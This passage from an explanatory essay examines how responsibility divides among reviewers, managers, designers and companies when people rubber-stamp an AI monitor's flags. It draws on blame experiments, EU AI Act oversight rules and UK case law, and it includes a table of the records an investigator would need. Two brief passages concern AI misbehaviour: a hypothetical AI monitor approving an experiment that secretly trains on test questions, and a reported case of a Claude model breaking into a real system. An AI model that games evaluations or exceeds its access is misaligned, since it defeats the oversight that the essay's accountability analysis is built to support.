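But a pilot who refuses to take off keeps the plane on the ground, while a reviewer who refuses to sign unread flags may see the company give the queue to someone else. In the example, a manager who requires a signature on all 1,080 flags is asking for at least 720 signatures without a careful reading. Blaming the reviewers more would not give them more time, and could make them more afraid to dismiss a flag.

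A reviewer who signs "I reviewed this case" after glancing at it is responsible for that false statement. If the case ends in a wrongful ban, whether they are also responsible for the ban depends on whether they could have caught the mistake with the time and file they had. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so, which they describe as an illusion of human control.

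A signature would mean more if the review tool offered "not reviewed" as a third option alongside "uphold" and "dismiss". Reviewers who ran out of time could then say so, and managers would have to decide what happens to those cases. If reviewers still signed cases they had not read, the argument for blaming them would be much stronger.

### How people assign blame

Those arguments are about who deserves blame, but journalists, juries and managers may assign it differently. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. The pair then did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which of them had caused it. Participants rated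 the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, some imagining themselves as the employee and others judging someone else.

| Experiment | Person rated | Human colleague | AI colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4 | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

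In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the colleague was an AI, even when they were rating themselves. The researchers think this is because people regard an AI as less autonomous, since it works within limits that others have set. Their data support this explanation better than the idea that people think the AI lacks a mind. They did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

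The stories left the cause of the mistake open, so the experiments don't test what happens when a person approves an error that a machine clearly made. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blame whoever broke a norm, and blame humans and machines about equally. A reviewer who didn't read the file has broken a fairly obvious norm, so people would probably blame that reviewer even if they knew the monitor made the original mistake.

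Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party reduced the blame people gave to the other. If that applies to monitoring, a company that draws attention to a careless reviewer will draw blame away from its monitor. But people don't always treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (2024), participants' responsibility ratings for operators, developers and the AI added up to more than 100%. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) that people assign some responsibility even to basic AI assistants they regard as tools.

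*Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith) found that people who believe automation is perfect blame the human analyst less and the AI more. A company that advertises its monitor as nearly infallible may therefore protect its reviewers from some blame, though probably unintentionally.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies and public bodies, not on individual reviewers. It separates providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed, from deployers, which use it. Its rules on human oversight cover only systems it classifies as high-risk.

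The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

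The two-person rule helps only if the second person catches false matches that the first misses. If each reviewer independently catches 20% of false matches and either can stop the process, together they catch 36%, but they still catch only 20% if both miss the same ones.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the three questions, and "support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't specify this. Deployers must also monitor the system in use, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in the listed high-risk areas, deployers must tell those people that it is being used.

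*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but design and context of use cause much of the bias. A provider that warns about it in a manual still can't shorten a deployer's queue. Awareness is also a weak requirement, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have only half a minute per flag.

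None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Sorting job applications, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
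| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | Safety components of products, such as in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, these rules may not cover most of the monitors described here. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples that include education, employment and access to essential services. A monitor used to manage employees could count as employment, but one that flags chatbot users or checks AI research doesn't clearly match any of the examples.

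It is also unclear how strictly authorities will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might require very little. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often assume an organisational chart documents their human oversight. A chart would identify the reviewer but would not show whether that reviewer can catch a wrong flag.

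Under the GDPR, the data controller, the body that determines why and how to process personal data, is accountable for the decision and must provide any human review the law requires (Levitina, 2024, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*). But the GDPR sets no quality requirements for reviewers, and the person affected has to accept whichever reviewer the controller provides. Levitina points out that if a company named a reviewer, treated the decision as human and did not mention the automation, the person would have little chance of discovering that the review was superficial.

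### Officials who adopt a machine's output

Public officials face additional rules. In the UK, a court can review whether an official made a decision lawfully, and Kazim and Tomlinson identify several existing principles that could apply to automation bias. Courts had not yet used them this way when their article appeared in 2023.

The closest match is the rule against fettering discretion: officials with a power to decide must not bind themselves to a fixed answer. The article cites *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister's policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister did so. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who always follows a risk score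 has arguably handed over the decision in the same way, although the case concerned deference to another minister rather than to a score.

An official may also act unlawfully by ignoring a relevant fact that the system left out, or by failing to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. These failures are often easier to prove. If a visa officer overlooked a document in the file, the applicant can point to the document without showing that a score caused the mistake.

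Officials' general over-reliance on a system is much harder to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a triage tool where every case it marks high-risk ends in a refusal. An applicant would need detailed data on past decisions, which the government may not collect or publish. Even complete data might not prove over-reliance, because a perfect tool with attentive officials would produce the same pattern. A seeded audit would provide far better evidence.

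If the applicant wins, the public body usually has to decide again, and the official doesn't normally face a penalty. This seems a sensible model for private companies too, even though these rules don't generally apply to them, because the banned novelist needs a proper decision more than they need the reviewer to be punished.

### A training rating and an AI-approved experiment

The balance of responsibility is different when a reviewer rates an AI's answer and a developer uses the rating to train a model. If the reviewer approves a wrong answer after seeing another AI's suggestion, the trained model may later repeat the mistake.

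The reviewer could have changed one rating among thousands, probably didn't know the right answer, and may not have known what the rating was for. The team that designed the rating tool had far more influence. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes than people who worked alone, by about 16 percentage points. If the suggestions caused that whole difference, they would add about 1,600 wrong ratings for every 10,000 mistakes by the model. Divided among 100 reviewers, that is 16 each, so no single reviewer would notice the problem or be able to fix it.

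The design team could have noticed the suggestions' influence on reviewers by comparing ratings made with and without them, and it had the authority to change the tool. Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to that team, or to managers if they refused to pay for the comparison. A reviewer who clicked through without reading would still be responsible for their ratings.

In Anthropic's August study of automated alignment research, AI monitors approved each experiment without human sign-off. Suppose a monitor had approved a method that secretly trained on test questions, and a company later used that method on a real model. The researchers had authority over the approval process. They wrote the rules, chose to rely on AI checks and could have had a person read a sample of the approvals. They also published this arrangement. An investigator could therefore trace the mistake to them more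 easily than if a tired reviewer had signed every approval.

But the researchers may not have decided to use the method on a real model. Whoever did would have needed to ask how the study checked its results, and could have ordered a new test first. If they used the method knowing that no person had checked the approvals, much of the responsibility would pass to them. The AI that approved the method helped cause the mistake, but it can't pay compensation or answer to a court, so treating it as responsible would leave the people affected with nobody to turn to.

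### How responsibility moves upstream

As reviewers lose the ability to correct a monitor, responsibility generally moves to the people who set up the review. A rough calculation shows how far. Let N be the number of wrong flags and a the share that reviewers actually overturn. Let b be the share that careful reviewers could overturn under current conditions, and c the share they could overturn with enough time and the full file. The wrong flags that reviewers uphold then divide into three parts:

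wrong flags upheld = N × (b − a) + N × (c − b) + N × (1 − c)

Reviewers could have prevented the first part by being more careful, and the managers and designers who set the conditions of review could have prevented the second. No reviewer would have caught the third, so responsibility for it lies with the people who built the monitor, set its threshold or chose to act on its flags.

The table applies this to 200 wrong flags, on the assumption that reviewers overturn no correct ones. Careful reviewers with enough time would overturn 160 of the 200. They could overturn about 48 when there are three times as many flags as they can read carefully, and about 20 when there are six times as many.

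| | Enough time, careful | Three times too many flags | Six times too many flags | Enough time, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned | 150 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Error sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wrong flags upheld | 50 | 160 | 184 | 184 |
| Reviewers could have prevented | 10 | 8 | 4 | 144 |
| Better conditions could have prevented | 0 | 112 | 140 | 0 |
| No reviewer would have caught | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

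In the first three columns, error sensitivity falls because the queue grows, and the number of mistakes that better conditions could have prevented rises from 0 to 140. The last column has the same error sensitivity as the third, but the reviewers had enough time and didn't use it. Low error sensitivity therefore shows that the reviewers aren't controlling the outcome, but not whose fault that is.

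An auditor can estimate b and c by giving the same planted flags to careful readers, first with the normal file and time limit, then with the full file and no time limit. The estimates will be approximate, and b depends on how much care one can reasonably expect from a reviewer at the end of a long shift.

The same calculation covers rational deference. If careful reviewers would uphold every flag because the monitor is more accurate than they are, c is close to zero and almost all the mistakes fall into the last group. Whoever decided to act on the monitor's flags is responsible for those mistakes, though the decision may have been a good one.

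The answer to the second question, about knowledge, can also change over time. Before an audit, managers might honestly believe that reviewers catch most mistakes. Once they learn that reviewers overturned only 16 of 200 wrong flags, they can no longer say so. This could give a company a reason to avoid audits, but the seeded audit described earlier took about 33 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. Choosing not to put in that time should count against a company that bans thousands of people.

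### Records for assigning responsibility afterwards

Investigators can answer the three questions only if the company kept the right records at the time. A log of names and verdicts covers little more than the reviewer's part.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The monitor's version, score and threshold, with the name of whoever approved the threshold and the error rates they expected | Whether that person knowingly accepted this kind of mistake |
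| Known weaknesses of the monitor and who received the list | What the builders knew and whether they passed it on |
| An exact copy of the file the reviewer saw, and whether they opened the original session | What the reviewer knew |
| The reviewer's first judgement, final verdict and time spent | Whether the flag changed the reviewer's mind |
| The queue, staff hours and targets for that week | Whether the reviewer had time to catch the mistake |
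| The reviewer's permissions, and any attempts to overturn a flag that a supervisor blocked | Whether the reviewer really had authority |
| Audit results, complaints from reviewers and the managers' replies | What managers knew and when |
| Each recommendation and decision after the review, with names and dates | Who made the final choice |

The last record would matter most where senior staff can overrule reviewers. The two sides in the dispute over OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge attack disagree on this point.

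The AI Act's logging rule would preserve only some of these records, even for a monitor it covers. It applies to logs the AI system generates automatically, so it would probably cover the monitor's score but not staffing records or the managers' emails. The rule's six-month minimum may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that a Claude model had broken into a real system in January 2026, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then.

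Detailed records of reviewers' work can also do harm if managers use them to set speed targets, as happened with Cigna's monthly scorecards. A company that keeps such records could use them only for audits and investigations. Because the company is one of the five candidates for responsibility, it has an interest in what the records show. An outside auditor should therefore hold a copy or be able to verify that nobody has changed them.
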